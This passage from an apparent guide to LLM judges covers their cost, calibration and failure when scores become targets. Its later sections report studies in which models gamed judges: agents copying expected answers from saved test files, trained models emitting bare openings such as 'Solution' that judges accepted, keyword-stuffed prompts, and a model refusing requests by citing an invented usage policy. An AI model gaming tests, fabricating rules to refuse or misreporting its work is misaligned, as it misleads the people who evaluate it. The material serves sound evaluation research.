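Adding a judge slows a pipeline, especially if its feedback triggers a rewrite. *DTScribe* (Fiter, Portocarrero and Oakes, 2026) measured this in a system that turns documents about a digital twin (a computer representation of a physical system) into a formal description of the twin. One language model extracts the details, and a second can check them and send them back for correction up to twice. Adding the judge raised the average run time from 317.5 to 905.1 seconds and improved accuracy by about 2%. The extraction step alone went from about one minute to nearly eleven.

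Feedback from a conventional program helped more in a later step. The program checks the finished description for syntax errors and contradictions, and the system can retry up to four times. This raised the share of valid descriptions by 39.6 percentage points for one medium-sized model, but by only 4.4 points for the smallest model.

The two results aren't directly comparable, because the judge checked content while the program checked form. The extraction was also 71–99% accurate without the judge, which left the judge little to correct. Fiter and colleagues recommend a judge loop only if the budget and schedule allow it. A single judging pass costs much less than a loop and avoids the risk that a poorly informed judge's complaints will make the answers worse.

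In the 1,000-answer example, most of the cost is people's time. Li and colleagues measured a cost of $12 per 1,000 judgments for GPT-6. At that rate, judging the 926 answers that reach the third stage would cost about $11, or more if the prompts include long documents. Reading the 63 flagged answers at ten minutes each would take more than ten hours. Reducing the judge's false-alarm rate from 5% to 2% would leave about 36 answers to read, so a more expensive judge could easily pay for itself.

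### The case for judges at scale

Practitioners defend judges mainly by arguing that people can't check everything. Stack Overflow's *Who watches the watchers?* (October 2025) argues that judges work reasonably well if they have reference answers and people keep spot-checking them. In tests by Stack Overflow's parent company, Prosus, judges with reference answers were 84% successful at recognising good answers to programming questions. An engineering director at Etsy, quoted in the article, recommends starting with human-labelled examples and then having several models check each other. Stack Overflow has a commercial interest in this argument because it licenses its collection of human answers.

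OpenAI uses a model to review every proposed change to the company's code. OpenAI reports that letting the reviewer search the whole repository and run code improved both recall and precision. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that more than 80% of developers' reactions to the reviews were positive. This suggests that developers find the comments useful, but it doesn't measure missed errors, because developers can't react to a bug the reviewer didn't mention. The reviewer and the code generator are also part of the same model, so they may share blind spots.

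Anthropic's documentation recommends many automatically graded questions over a few that people grade by hand. That is good advice only if the judge's errors are random, because adding questions doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

The best argument for using a judge is that some claims can't be checked with less effort. A lookup can't determine whether an explanation fits the user's problem, and often nobody has time to read every answer. Even *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* keeps a judge in its pipeline for questions that no fixed rule can settle.

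### When the judge's score becomes a target

A judge's measured error rates may stop applying once a team uses the judge's scores to choose or train a system. Suppose 10% of a model's answers contain errors that the judge can detect, and another 5% contain errors that it can't. If the judge catches 80% of the detectable errors and the team discards every flagged answer, answers with detectable errors fall to about 2% of the original set, while those with undetectable errors stay at 5%. The undetectable errors then make up about 70% of the total, up from a third.

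#### Choosing answers and prompts

Some systems generate several answers and deliver the one with the highest score. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Compared with a random choice, choosing the answer the judge scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have, even though the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would consider acceptable.

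Much of the correlation arose because the judge and the reference agreed on which prompts tended to get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. The judge also gave equal scores to about two-thirds of the pairs of similar answers. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement it achieved from 21% to 61%, though some of those pairs were deliberately easy, which inflated the result.

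Rewriting prompts to get a higher score from a judge can raise the score without improving the work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge gave higher scores to explanations that contained certain keywords, and an optimiser changed an agent's prompt so that every explanation contained them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

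In another case, agents opened saved results from earlier tests and copied the expected answers. They scored 100% on a set of contracts, compared with 68.1% when they had no access to the files. A faulty test case revealed the copying, because it required them to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no agent would do if it analysed the contract honestly. The project now deliberately includes an impossible case in its test sets and investigates any perfect score.

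#### Training a model against a judge

Reinforcement learning repeats this selection thousands of times. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a model stopped solving problems and produced only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked these as correct even though it had the reference answer. Other judges had the same weakness to varying degrees. GPT-4o accepted a single colon as a correct answer up to 35% of the time, while Claude 4 rarely accepted such responses on a set of general questions. Retraining a judge with 20,000 examples of empty openings labelled as wrong almost eliminated the problem.

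Patching one trick doesn't reveal which one a model will find next. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, point out that training can reinforce a trick only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. They multiply the two rates:

exposure = share of responses that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

A trick's exposure is the share of responses in which it earns a reward. A trick that appears in 2% of responses and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 1.2%. One that appears in 0.5% of responses and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of only 0.45%. In all 12 main runs where a model exploited the judge, it first exploited the trick with the highest exposure. That trick also had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs.

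A judge that was highly accurate on ordinary answers could still be exploited. On hard problems, models exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs, but the less accurate one in only one of three. The experiment was artificial in one respect, because the small model almost never used these tricks on its own and the researchers had to add them to its earlier training. Models also exploited the judges only on hard problems, where a trick is often the only way to earn a reward.

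**Errors that the rubric doesn't cover.** A judge can apply its criteria correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger models check the judge's decisions. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

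Even so, the answers got worse in ways the rubric hardly measured. When the three models assessed medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors. The study doesn't prove that this imbalance caused the decline, but a rubric for technical advice could easily have the same flaw. If it rewards an answer for each option and default it mentions, without checking whether they are correct, it encourages longer answers that have more chances to be wrong.

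A second judge may miss the same fabrication as the first. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a judge that reasons before it scores. The model learned to refuse requests by citing a usage policy it had invented, and then to state that the refusal was appropriate. This also fooled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, neither of which had supplied the training rewards. On a public creative-writing benchmark, the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Looking up the policy would have shown that it didn't exist.

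**Random errors do less harm.** In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short programming exercises and corrupted the test results. Reversing all the results for a group of answers 20% of the time lowered the final score by about one percentage point or less, although the uncertainty allows for a loss of about three points. Reversing results with probability *p* multiplies the average training signal by 1 − 2*p*, so at 20% the signal keeps its direction and 60% of its strength.

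The researchers chose new errors at random each time, so this result doesn't cover persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with real language-model judges, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.871 with a larger judge and 0.704 with a smaller one. Both scores were still above the starting score of 0.487, though each came from a single run. An imperfect judge can therefore be useful in training if the team measures progress with checks that aren't used in training, such as lookups, hidden tests and human labels.

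### Keeping the pipeline up to date

Error rates also change when nobody trains against the judge. Stack Overflow reports that, over 25 months, a given model performed about 12–14% worse each year on a benchmark built from recent programming questions. The benchmark tested answering rather than judging, but a judge that relies on memory will probably have the same trouble.

A team should rerun its calibration when it changes the judge, the judge's prompt or the model that writes the answers, and when an important library or its documentation changes. If the records from each stage include version numbers, the team can find every verdict that a new release might affect and recheck only those claims.

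The labels in the test set can become outdated too. If the team moves to Helm 4 but still labels the old `--post-renderer` instruction as correct, the test will count a judge's correct flag as a false alarm.

Repeated calibration on the same answers also gradually overfits the judge's prompt to them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge of code quality reached 80% exact agreement on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54. Each round should therefore include some new answers. Errors found in the random sample of passed answers are especially useful, because every earlier stage missed them. Anthropic also recommends turning failures that users report into test cases, and says that 20 to 50 cases are enough at first, because early changes to a system usually have large effects.

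Between calibrations, the team can track how many answers each stage flags. If lookups suddenly flag twice as many, the answers may have gotten worse, or a library may have released a version that isn't in the list yet. Reading ten of the new flags will usually show which it is.
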